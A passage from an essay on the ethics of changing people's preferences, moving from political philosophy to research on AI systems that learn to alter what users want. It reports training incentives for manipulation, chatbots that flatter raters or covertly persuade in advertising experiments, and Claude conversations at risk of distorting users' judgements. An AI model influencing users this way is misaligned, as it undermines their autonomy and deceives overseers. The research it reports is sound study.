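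Benn and Lazar think that a voter who does switch has only a modest complaint, because an attempt that is unlikely to work shows her less disrespect than one that is certain to work. This is doubtful, because someone who drugged a million cups of coffee with a pill that worked one time in 200 would show every drinker a great deal of disrespect, though some of that disrespect would come from the drugging itself. Their argument about the group doesn't depend on this point. They add that stochastic manipulation can do damage even when it fails, since people who believe that others' opinions are controlled by someone else have little reason to debate with them.

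Benn and Lazar conclude that automated influence creates a crisis of legitimacy. It is a new way of exercising power, and because it developed in private business, its only claim to legitimacy is the consent of the people it affects. Benn and Lazar have shown that this consent is weak. A central authority could hold companies to common standards, but governments already have great power over their citizens, and giving them the same access to people's digital lives would be worse. Leaving reform to the companies would entrench their power. Benn and Lazar offer no ready solution, but say that users need new ways of governing their digital lives together.

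Benn and Lazar hold that nobody has an individual claim to a particular distribution of power, so a community has to decide together which distribution it wants. On their argument, the woman with the assistant can campaign for different rules, but she can't demand that the company change them for her sake. Pettit's account gives her a more personal complaint, because she herself depends on the company's goodwill.

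The structural approach also helps with the case of the thousand companies that each alter one of a woman's tastes. Pettit denies that people form a dominating group merely because they could act together, so if the companies never coordinate, they don't dominate her either individually or together. Other philosophers, such as Dorothea Gädeke, think that social systems can dominate people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard reply that such systems only make it easier for particular agents to dominate. People have a reason to change the system on either view, but the woman counts as dominated only on Gädeke's.

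### Is having the power as bad as using it?

If the power itself is objectionable, a company that could change its users' tastes but never does seems as bad as one that does so every day. Lovett (2024), in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, discusses the same problem about threats. Lovett holds that a mugger wrongs his victim by subordinating her, because he gains far more power over what she does than she has over what he does. But a mugger who walks past her with his gun hidden seems to have the same power, since he could draw it at any moment, and he hasn't wronged her in the same way.

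Lovett answers that someone has less power over others when he would lose or risk more by using it. Before the mugger draws his gun, he would have to risk prison, retaliation and killing somebody to control the woman. Once he has drawn it, he has taken on most of these risks. He can then make her hand over her wallet, jump or dance at little further risk, so he has much more power over her than before.

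The solution implies that a threat makes little difference when the person making it would lose nothing by carrying it out. Lovett imagines a king who beheads people for trivial offences and whom nobody dares resist. The king tells his jester to be funny or die. Lovett thinks the jester was in about as bad a position before he heard the threat, because the king could already have killed him without losing anything. Executing him would be a further and much more serious wrong.

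Lovett doesn't apply this account to preferences. He treats manipulation and indoctrination as wrongs against autonomy because they work by giving people unfitting attitudes. Applying his account to preference shaping therefore extends it, and the extension only partly works.

The extended account works best for influences that make later influence easier. Suppose the woman has used the assistant for a year. The company now has her trust and a detailed record of what she responds to, and it could change her next taste with a small adjustment to the software. Gaining that position is a bit like drawing the gun. By contrast, a soft-drink company that has run one campaign has to pay for the next. Someone who drugs the carpenter and then leaves town has done something terrible, but he has no further power over him. So the extended account can explain what is wrong with gaining lasting power over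 a person's preferences, but not what is wrong with every change to them.

It also puts the company closer to the king than to the mugger, because changing people's tastes is usually legal and people who don't notice it can't retaliate, so the company loses little by doing it. As far as power goes, a company that has this power but doesn't use it is then almost as objectionable as one that does. This is easier to accept if the users whose tastes were changed also have other complaints, such as having lost touch with their friends. The same reasoning suggests outside inspection as a remedy. If inspectors would probably catch the company and fine it heavily, it has less power over its users even in years when it does nothing wrong.

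### The fair value of the political liberties

Rawls has his own egalitarian argument about politics. He distinguishes a liberty from its worth. All citizens have the same basic liberties, he says, but richer and more powerful citizens can do more with them. He mostly accepts this inequality if the worst-off citizens could do even less with their liberties under a more equal arrangement. The exception is the political liberties, such as the rights to vote and run for office, whose *fair value* he says society must guarantee. In his later formulation, everyone must have a fair opportunity to hold office and influence political decisions, whatever their social or economic position.

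Rawls gives two main reasons for guaranteeing the fair value of the political liberties. First, the political process has limited space, so people with more money can combine to crowd out the rest. Second, its decisions set the rules for everything else. He would not extend this guarantee to every liberty. Some believers, for example, feel obliged to build cathedrals or make long pilgrimages, and giving them extra money for this would set citizens against one another.

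Wealthy people can threaten the fair value of the political liberties by shaping what other citizens want from politics. Rawls warns that if they are allowed to use their private means to control public debate, they will eventually gain dominant influence over legislation, at least on matters where they agree, which tend to be those that protect their advantages. They can gain this influence without bribing anyone. This is why Rawls was dismayed by *Buckley v. Valeo*, the 1976 decision in which the United States Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending. He thought the Court worried too much about corruption and missed the need for a fair political procedure.

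A newspaper owner might spend twenty years and most of a fortune persuading people that inheritance taxes are unjust. If every article is honest and readers think the arguments over before they change their minds, they have little to complain about under accounts of manipulation. But if the other side can't afford to reach the same readers, the campaign may violate the fair value of the political liberties. All citizens then have a complaint, including those who never read the newspapers and those who still support the tax.

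Rawls's remedies include public funding for parties, limits on large contributions and a wide distribution of property. He also sets three conditions on regulating political speech. The rules must not restrict its content, must not unduly burden any group, and must be rationally designed to achieve fair value. So the law could limit what the owner spends on campaigning, but could not ban arguments against the tax. By extension, it might limit how far any platform may promote its owner's political views, but could not require platforms to hide particular opinions.

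The guarantee is meant to give citizens with similar gifts and motivation a similar chance of influence. It doesn't make everyone equally persuasive, so a brilliant preacher with no money may still change many votes. It also doesn't protect the buyers of soft drinks, because their tastes are not political. Some cases fall in between. A campaign that makes people love large cars may also make them vote against fuel taxes, although it never mentions politics.

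### Friends, teachers and a public broadcaster

Suppose that during a thirty-year friendship, one friend has made the other love opera and has come to love climbing because of the other. Each has great power over what the other wants, but Lovett objects only to unequal power, so he can approve of the friendship. He says the same about loving partners. Pettit's account, as Lovett reads it, implies that such people dominate each other, which is hard to believe.

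Many friendships are less equal. Lovett describes Ben, a people-pleaser who does whatever his friends want. Lovett says they don't wrong him by having this power, because they can't stop him from wanting to please them. That is plausible, but they can control how they use it. If one of them gradually got Ben to give up every interest the two didn't share, Ben would have a complaint that Lovett's reply doesn't answer.

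The cello teacher has much more influence over her pupil than the pupil has over her. Lovett says that adult students waive their claim against unequal power when they choose to study with someone. Children can't waive it, but he thinks their claim is weaker because they are less able to make rational decisions. He also thinks a parent's duty to protect a child outweighs it. That duty doesn't easily justify the teacher's influence, since no child needs the cello for protection. It is also a little worrying that people have the weakest claim at the age when others can most easily shape what they want. A better defence of the teacher is that her power is limited. The girl can refuse to practise, her parents can stop the lessons, and her other teachers and friends influence her too. A teacher at a remote boarding school who controlled whom the girl met and what she read would be harder to defend,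 even if he taught her equally well.

The hardest of these cases is a public broadcaster that reaches nearly every household and has shaped a country's taste in music, comedy and food for generations. No viewer has nearly as much influence over the broadcaster. Lovett suggests two ways to make unequal power less objectionable, and both could apply here. One is outside control, as when elected representatives supervise the police and voters can replace the representatives. The other is inner restraint, as when a judge cares too much about justice to misuse her position. Republicans such as Pettit would give little weight to inner restraint, because slaves with a good master are still not free. They would want the broadcaster to have a public charter, an independent board and a complaints procedure that can force it to change, however decent its producers are.

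If ministers can dismiss the broadcaster's board, they can use the broadcaster to shape the preferences of the voters who are supposed to hold them to account. An independent board prevents this, but viewers may still judge the broadcaster by tastes it gave them. Rival channels and a free press help by giving viewers something to compare it with. With these safeguards, the egalitarian view is compatible with a broadcaster that has more influence than most private companies.

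But accountability doesn't settle which methods the broadcaster may use. Suppose a large majority votes to let it make people keener on exercise by showing images in its programmes too briefly for anyone to notice. The public controls the broadcaster and could end the practice at the next vote, but a viewer who voted against it could still object that the broadcaster was changing what she wanted without giving her any chance to notice.

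## Which of a person's preferences should judge the change

Suppose the hidden images work on a viewer who voted against them. A year later she loves running, and when she learns why, she says she is glad. The broadcaster can cite her approval in its defense, while its critics can point to her vote. Much of the disagreement about influencing preferences depends on whether a person's preferences before or after the change should count.

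### Before or after?

Sunstein (2017) tests many nudges by whether they make people better off by their own judgement, and points out in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that this test is ambiguous. It works well when people already know what they want, as when a clearer sign helps a traveller find her platform, or when they want help with self-control. But some nudges produce the preferences by which people later judge them. Workers whose employer enrols them in a pension at 3 per cent of their pay may be content with that rate, and might have been just as content with 6 per cent. If so, both rates pass the test, and it doesn't tell the employer which to choose.

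Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same gap in much larger decisions. They discuss *transformative experiences*, which teach a person something she could not have learned without them and also change such things as her core preferences and goals (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Transformative Experience*). A woman who has a child may be happy that she did, but she might have been equally happy had she stayed childless. Paul and Sunstein think her welfare might settle which choice is better, but they see serious questions about whether anyone can compare such different lives.

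When an influence changes someone's preferences, her later approval is also weaker evidence that it helped her than it seems. Suppose a course is equally likely to help or harm the people who take it, and 80 per cent of those it helps are glad afterwards, compared with 20 per cent of those it harms. If a student is glad, there is an 80 per cent chance that the course helped her. Now suppose the course also makes people fond of whatever it has done to them, so that 95 per cent of those it helps and 90 per cent of those it harms are glad. Her gladness then raises the chance that it helped her from 50 per cent to only about 51 per cent.

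Regret would be more informative. Only 5 per cent of students who benefit from the course regret it, compared with 10 per cent of those it harms, so a student who regrets it is twice as likely to have been harmed as helped. By the same reasoning, we should pay more attention if the woman with the AI assistant says she misses her friends than if she says she enjoys her evenings online.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, finds further problems with appeals to later gladness. He describes Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months, the virus will pose no risk. If she conceives now, she will come to love that child and be glad she didn't wait, since waiting would have produced a different child. Yet it seems clear that she should wait. She would be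 just as glad of the later child, so her future feelings favour neither choice, and her present preference for a child without the illness should decide.

People who say they are glad are also making the wrong comparison. A diner might have to choose between two set menus, each of which comes with a pill. The first pill makes him love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and dessert is the sorbet. The second makes him hate sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less, and dessert is the ice cream. With the first menu he will wish he had the ice cream, and with the second he will be glad he doesn't have the sorbet. Pettigrew thinks he should choose the first, because he will love what he eats. He should compare how much he will value each dessert if he gets it, not how he will rank it against the one he missed.

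Letting the earlier preferences decide has the opposite fault, because it can block growth. At nine, the cello pupil had no interest in music and was in no position to judge a life spent with it. But earlier preferences can count either as evidence about how a change will turn out or as a decision the person has a right to make. A carpenter may refuse the chess pill because he won't give up his wife and friends, even if he accepts that he would love his new life. His later satisfaction couldn't prove him wrong, because his refusal wasn't a prediction about how satisfied he would be.

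The pupil had no wish to play the cello, but she hadn't made this kind of refusal, so lending her one didn't overrule her. Respecting people's earlier decisions therefore allows most growth, as long as we don't treat every absence of a wish as a refusal. It does rule out some growth, because people occasionally refuse the thing that would have changed their minds.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

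Pettigrew's own proposal takes account of a person's preferences at every time. He compares a person to a company that consists of her past, present and future selves, with her present self as chief executive. The value she should give to a possible future s is

V(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)

Here Uᵢ(s) is how highly she values that future at time i if it comes about, and αᵢ is the weight given to her self at that time. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. She then uses her present beliefs to estimate how likely each future is, and picks the option with the highest expected value.

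In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri can become a conservation officer or join the police. Police work would frustrate her as she is now, but she expects that she would come to value conformity by doing it. The conservation job is worth 6 by her past, present and future values. Police work is worth 2 by her past and present values and 18 by the values she would acquire. If her future self has weight w, police work is worth 2(1 − w) + 18w, which is more than 6 when w is above a quarter. With equal weights for her past, present and future selves, police work is worth about 7.3, so it ranks above the conservation job.

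Pettigrew doesn't think a person's selves should always get equal weight, because equal weighting could imply that someone in an oppressive society should learn to like the oppression instead of fighting it. He proposes giving more weight to selves whose values are close to the person's present ones. He also gives more weight to selves that share memories and beliefs with the present self, and to those whose sacrifices have benefited it.

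This helps with the carpenter's pill. On the mixed view of created preferences, the satisfaction from a strong enough pill could outweigh his marriage. On Pettigrew's view, the more extreme the new self's love of chess, the further that self is from the present one, and the less weight its preferences get. If that weight falls fast enough, even a stronger pill would not outweigh the marriage.

In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) objects that Pettigrew's theory gives limited practical guidance because it leaves open how much weight a person's present and later selves should get. Pettigrew describes Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do this now, but knows that he will have other plans for the money when he retires. Pettigrew thinks he should commit it, since his present self counts for more. Burri then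 imagines Fernanda, who would now rather spend the money on quirky portraits but will want to give it to charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give her later self more weight because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory can accommodate this, but the weights would then depend on a moral judgement that already settles the case.

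Gradual influence is another difficulty. The assistant changed the woman's tastes so slowly that her self in any given week was close to her self the next week, and would have given that later self's preferences nearly full weight. But at the start of the year, she might have given hardly any weight to the preferences she had by the end. A company that judged each step by how close the earlier and later selves were could approve every step of a change that it would have to reject as a whole.

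Pettigrew asks how a person should choose for herself. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a later summary for Open for Debate, he says the present self has something like a moral duty to give weight to the selves its decisions affect. But the decision still belongs to the present self. Someone who drugs the carpenter takes that decision away from him, even if the weighted sum is higher for chess.

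### How the new preference formed

A later self's closeness doesn't show how it came by its values. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, a 2026 essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Pettigrew asks when consent counts if injustice has shaped the preferences behind it. Suppose a woman sincerely puts everyone else first because her family punished her whenever she sought anything for her own enjoyment. A guest admires an ornament and she offers it to him. Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong for the guest to take it, though perhaps less wrong than if she hadn't offered.

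He contrasts her with Holt, who never wanted children but has one under pressure from a partner and from a society that penalises childless people. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees parenthood, and games that used to seem dull and repetitive now seem like a way to bond. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew thinks this consent is fully effective.

Unjust pressure helped to produce both preferences. According to Pettigrew, they differ because Holt came to value parenthood by paying attention to it, which left Holt room to decide what to think, while fear of punishment left the woman with the ornament much less room. This helps to fill a gap in Enoch's account, which says that injustice undermines a preference only if it shaped the preference "in the appropriate way". The kidnapped woman came to love the piano by playing it, so on Pettigrew's account her love of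 it can be fully hers.

The same idea suggests that a person's later approval of a change is worth more if she formed the new preference by paying attention to the thing itself. The cello pupil listened to a lot of music, while the soft-drink campaign mostly drew attention to rich and admired people. The pill would have made the carpenter love chess even if he had never seen a board.

The woman with the assistant is a harder case. She spent hours paying attention to the games and videos, although the company influenced what she attended to. But she came to care less about her friends because she saw less of them, not because she paid closer attention to them. Her new liking for videos may therefore be her own even if her loss of interest in her friends is not.

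### A formal version of the problem

Engineers face the same question when they train an AI system to serve people whose preferences it can change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set the problem out mathematically. They start from the *Markov decision process*, the standard model of a system that acts step by step to collect as much reward as possible. In that model, a single *reward function* scores every action. Carroll and colleagues allow the reward function to change. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* has five parts:

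M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of situations the world can be in, and A is the set of actions the system can take. Θ is the set of the person's possible mental states, which include her preferences. Each mental state θ has a reward function R_θ, which scores actions as she would in that state. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a leads from situation s and mental state θ to situation s′ and mental state θ′.

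An action can therefore change both the world and the standard by which the person judges it. Treating θ as part of the situation and using a single function that depends on θ and everything else doesn't help, because someone still has to decide whether that function should score an action by the preferences the person has at the time or by some others.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and gives the first showing a score of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each further showing a score of 100. If the system stops, he goes back to his old self. Suppose doing nothing always scores zero and the system acts three times. The table shows how a plan to show him conspiracy theories every time fares under each of the eight objectives the researchers compare.

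| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Total for the plan | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those Bob has at that step | 100 | Rewards making him easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those he has at the end | 300 | Disregards his earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those he has at the start | −300 | Can keep him from changing his mind |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had at that step without the system | −300 | Gives up on helping him improve on them |
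| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Not allowed | Can leave the system little to do |
| Myopic reward | Those he has at that step, with no regard for later steps | −100 at the first step | Makes the system less capable and still permits some bad influence |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | −300 or 300 | The designer must choose the set |
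| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | Every set he could come to have | Not allowed | Often permits only doing nothing |

Maximizing real-time reward can favor converting Bob, even though it may look like the fairest objective because it uses his current preferences at every moment. The first showing gives a reward of −100 and each later one gives 100, so converting him produces a net gain once there are at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a system can change someone's preferences once and for all. If the change makes possible a higher average reward than the system could get without it, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to make the change. Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either, because a misleading headline gets a click at once and loses the reader's trust only later.

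Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to a common way of training chatbots, in which people judge finished answers. A chatbot trained this way can do well by flattering the judges or hiding information from them.

Initial reward protects Bob in this example. But if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would have kept him one, and would have converted him back if he ever lost interest. This objective can also make people miserable. Derek has always wanted to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. A system that scores his life by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though, as a poet, he would score every step −10.

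The last objective in the table is the most cautious. It allows a plan only if the plan ranks at least as high as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. This resembles Dixit and Norman's test, but with every possible later self as a judge. If the system could turn someone into a fanatic, the fanatic's preferences can rule out a plan even if the system never turns the person into one.

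Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either lead to unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their simple examples show that each objective can fail, but don't measure how often it would. They also assume that the system has accurate information about people's preferences and how these would change. Real systems have to estimate both, which makes the practical problem harder. Even so, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

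Good and bad influence can also produce the same numbers. If we replace the conspiracy theories with cello practice, which a child hates at first and then loves, the table stays the same, but real-time reward now seems to give the right answer. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. A designer therefore needs information that isn't in the model, such as how the person came to like the new thing.

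Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that developers of recommender systems give a defective justification when they say that they simply estimate what users prefer and offer it to them, because research on these systems has no coherent account of how choices, preferences and welfare are related. The problem gets worse if a system helps to create the preferences it satisfies. Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that a system can improve its predictions by making its users more predictable. Suppose it correctly predicts 60 per cent of a woman's clicks in January and 90 per cent in December. It may have learned what she likes, or it may have narrowed her tastes, in which case the higher figure doesn't show that it is serving her better.

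### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin think the only way to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones is to learn about users' *meta-preferences*, their preferences about what to prefer. Pettigrew's example of Giang shows how this could help. Giang values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more. He expects that spending time with his friend Gail would have this effect. By his present values, evenings with her would be a waste, but his meta-preference gives him a reason to go that doesn't depend on his being glad afterwards.

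People also care how their preferences change. Franklin and colleagues call these concerns *preference-change preferences*. Giang might welcome Gail's influence and still object if someone hypnotised him to produce the same result. Similarly, the viewer who voted against the hidden images may have wanted to enjoy exercise all along, but not to have a broadcaster bring this about without her noticing. If so, her later love of running would resolve only part of her complaint.

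Meta-preferences are hard to learn from behaviour, because a click on a guilty pleasure looks the same as a click on something the user is glad to like. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) argues that recommender systems frustrate people's desires about what to desire by relying on such uninformative signals. Brown also thinks recommendations can help users understand themselves better by leading them to question their identity.

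Asking users would avoid some of the guesswork. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could warn a user how a recommendation might change her preferences and ask whether she was comfortable with that, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also tell her what it thinks she likes and let her correct it. But they admit that a system might first change her meta-preferences and then get her permission for everything else. Hahn had the same worry about people's rankings of their possible selves. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are fairly stable, since a nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, but they don't know how easily a recommender system could change them.

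Harsanyi and others appeal instead to what a person would want after calm and informed reflection. Franklin and colleagues reply that this standard depends on a meta-preference for calm reflection, which not everyone shares. Some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Franklin and colleagues also warn against letting a weak meta-preference automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, someone who faintly wishes she didn't love silly films may still be better off watching them.

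Even a strong meta-preference can conflict with what the person wants later. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to drop that rule and order fast food. If she is just tired of salads, she is entitled to change her mind, and the assistant should probably place the order. But its developers may have trained it to maximise her later satisfaction, and it may have spent months soothing her worries about her health because this satisfied her more than encouragement to eat well. In that case, its own influence may explain her new request, and it should at least remind her of the first one and why she made it.

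## Whether AI systems change what their users want

Alice's assistant may have weakened her wish to eat well even though its developers only wanted her to be satisfied. Many researchers worry about systems changing people's preferences in order to score well on some other target. Researchers can fairly easily show how this could happen, but it is much harder to find out whether it does and how long the changes last. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2025 and 2026.

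### How a system can learn to change its users

Suppose an assistant suggests one activity each evening, either a hike or a short video, and scores a point whenever its user accepts. At first she accepts 60 per cent of the hikes and 50 per cent of the videos. Hikes don't change her tastes, but each video makes her 5 percentage points more likely to accept the next one, up to a limit of 90 per cent. The table shows the assistant's expected score.

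| | First evening | First 5 evenings | First 30 evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always suggest a hike | 0.6 | 3.0 | 18.0 |
| Always suggest a video | 0.5 | 3.0 | 25.2 |

An assistant that maximised only tonight's score would suggest a hike, but videos score 40 per cent more over a month. Developers can train such a system by letting it try different suggestions and strengthening whatever raises the total score. If they count the score over whole months, the training will tend to favour videos, even if the software has no concept of taste. This can happen without anyone intending the woman to give up hiking or noticing that she has.

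The same thing can happen when a system is trained to win approval, since a chatbot trained on people's ratings may do well by flattering them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that an authoritative tone may also earn good ratings for wrong answers.

Ammann discusses a third target, accurate prediction, in *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*. A firm that decides what millions of people see can improve its predictions by steering people toward the behaviour it predicts, as well as by learning more about them. This is *performative prediction*, and a firm's ability to change people in this way is its *performative power*. A weather forecaster, by contrast, can improve only by learning more about the weather, because forecasts don't affect the rain.

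In Ammann's example, an assistant improves its performance by narrowing a user's tastes until he always asks for a burger and fries. Ashton and Franklin raised the same problem about predicting users' clicks. The change also fails Ammann's test of legitimacy, because the assistant's choice of suggestions makes it harder for the user to change course.

A commenter on Ammann's essay objects that most recommender systems don't work like this. They pick the item that a user is most likely to click on now, regardless of how it will change her. Clickbait gets clicks but may make her less predictable later. Even a system that plans ahead gains nothing by making people predictable if unpredictable people would give it a higher score. The commenter therefore distinguishes accidental side effects, such as television's effects on people's habits, from influence that a system's training rewards. Ammann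 largely agrees, and adds that some of the pressure toward predictability comes from firms' pursuit of profit.

This objection limits the argument about prediction, but short-sighted software can still change people's tastes. A company might test two versions of its assistant for a month, neither planning beyond the current evening, and keep the one people used more. Carroll and colleagues warn that repeated adjustments like this could favour long-term influence. They also noted in 2023 that many platforms seemed to be considering systems that plan for long-term engagement, partly to reduce clickbait. Such systems would have more opportunity to change people slowly, and their influence would be harder to detect.

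Early research on this problem relied on formal models and simulated users. Evans and Kasirzadeh used a simple model of a recommender to show that a system rewarded for its total score over time has an incentive to influence users' preferences. Such results depend on assumptions about how people respond, so researchers have to study real people to learn how they actually do.

### Why it is hard to say what a system intends

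Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an *incentive* to change someone's preferences if doing so would increase its reward during training. In the example, suggesting videos makes the woman like them more, so she accepts more of them. The system may never act on this incentive, perhaps because its training was too short or it rarely tried suggesting videos several nights in a row.

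*Intent* is meant to pick out the systems that reliably act on such incentives. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an effect if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. They discuss a more exact definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, on which an action is intentional, roughly, if three conditions hold:

1. The system performed the action.
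2. It could have done something else.
3. Given its own model of the world and its own goals, no alternative was better.

The last condition is very hard to check in a trained system. The developers know which score they used in training, but they usually can't inspect the system's goals or its model of the world. The assistant may contain something like a prediction that videos will make the woman want more videos, or training may only have strengthened a tendency to suggest videos to people like her. Its suggestions could be the same in both cases.

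Researchers could instead test how the system adapts to a setting where videos no longer affect what people like. An assistant that had been planning its influence should go back to suggesting hikes. But researchers don't agree on how to measure intent, or on how much evidence of planning is enough.

Leaving intent out of the definition causes a different problem. During training, a system may randomly try something that harms a user without her noticing. If this also raises the system's score, the behavior involves incentive, covertness and harm, but calling it manipulation seems too broad if the system doesn't do it consistently. Carroll and colleagues also stress that designers are responsible for their systems' safety, whatever we say about the systems' intent. This fits Klenk's view that manipulation can be a kind of negligence.

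The other two features are also hard to measure. *Covertness* is the degree to which someone is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Researchers can ask users whether they noticed any influence, but the question may prompt them to say yes. To judge *harm*, we have to compare the woman's life with the life she would have had without the assistant, and it isn't clear whether she would have used a rival assistant or none at all. Treating all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid this problem, but it would also condemn a program that arranges mathematics exercises so that pupils learn more, even if the pupils had asked for it.

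In many experiments, researchers tell a chatbot to persuade people, which avoids the question of intent. These experiments can show how easily a chatbot can influence someone, but not how often ordinary training produces chatbots that do so without being told to.

### Advertising inside a conversation

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of how people react to hidden advertising. The final version, *Ads that Talk Back*, appeared in an ACM journal in December 2025. In the study, 179 people each used one of three chatbots for about half an hour, on tasks such as planning meals and writing cover letters. One chatbot had no advertising. Another inferred each user's interests and worked suitable products into its answers. The third did the same but added a small "Sponsored" link.

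Depending on the group, between 67 and 88 per cent of people shown advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it. When the chatbots ran on GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models tested, people rated the one with unlabelled advertising as more credible and helpful than the one without advertising. Some mistook the product links for references. When asked about advertising in chatbots, many participants called it manipulative or intrusive.

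Tang and colleagues measured people's beliefs and attitudes at the end of a single session, but not what they bought or whether they still liked the products a week later.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured real choices in two experiments, in which 2,012 regular eBook readers each chose a book to receive. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would take a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

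| How the sponsored books were promoted | Share of people who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made no significant difference unless the chatbot tried to persuade people. The warning and labels didn't significantly reduce its influence. When the chatbot hid its purpose, only 14.6 per cent of people reported noticing any bias.

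Salvi and colleagues then offered everyone a dollar for their book. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. So the people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot seemed to value their books about as much as everyone else. When they learned which books were sponsored and could choose again, the share who kept their books fell by about 5 percentage points.

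This is good evidence that a chatbot can change what people choose, but weaker evidence that it can change what they prefer. The chatbot described the books, so it may have changed people's beliefs about them. Many readers may also have been nearly indifferent between several books, in which case a slight influence could have decided their choice. The experiments don't show whether anyone's taste in books had changed a month later.

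Chatbots can also change opinions, but knowing more about a person doesn't always make a chatbot much more persuasive. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that tailoring political arguments to individuals had only a small effect compared with the choice of model, its training and its rhetorical strategy. But Matz and colleagues found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more influential, including in consumer marketing.

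### What people ask Claude to judge for them

These experiments don't measure how often chatbots influence people's values in everyday use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the team had Claude models classify and summarise the conversations.

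One thing they looked for was *value judgment distortion potential*, which arises when someone hands moral judgements over to the assistant. In a typical severe case, a user repeatedly asks whether her partner is manipulating her. Claude calls him toxic and tells her to leave, without helping her work out what she wants from the relationship, and she accepts its judgement.

Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases of this kind. Risks were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8 per cent of which showed moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

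These figures measure only the risk of distortion, since a user who asks for Claude's verdict may get one that she would have reached anyway. The researchers found no conversation in the sample with clear signs that Claude had distorted someone's value judgements. They did find signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. In some of the latter conversations, users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it.

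The absence of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that Claude didn't change anyone's values, because the researchers could detect a case only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. The more completely an assistant changed a user's values, the less likely that user would be to complain.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Those with signs that users' values had actually been distorted got a much lower share, partly because these signs often included regret. But users who had adopted false beliefs gave a higher share of positive ratings than average, so ratings are a poor guide to harm.

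If a company trained an assistant directly on such ratings, it might reward the assistant for making people's judgements for them. The researchers tested this with a *preference model*, which predicts which answers people will prefer and can supply the score in training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over users' judgements or decisions, or to confirm their false beliefs, and generated 32 answers to each. Picking the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share that did what the prompts invited. So the model gave no strong incentive to produce such answers, but did little to discourage them. The prompts were artificial, and an assistant trained to maximise the time users spend online might face different incentives.

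### Changes that last beyond the conversation

A conversation can briefly affect people's values even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Before writing the second of three pieces of advice, the participants either discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes or read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers told the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything, and named no values in the instructions.

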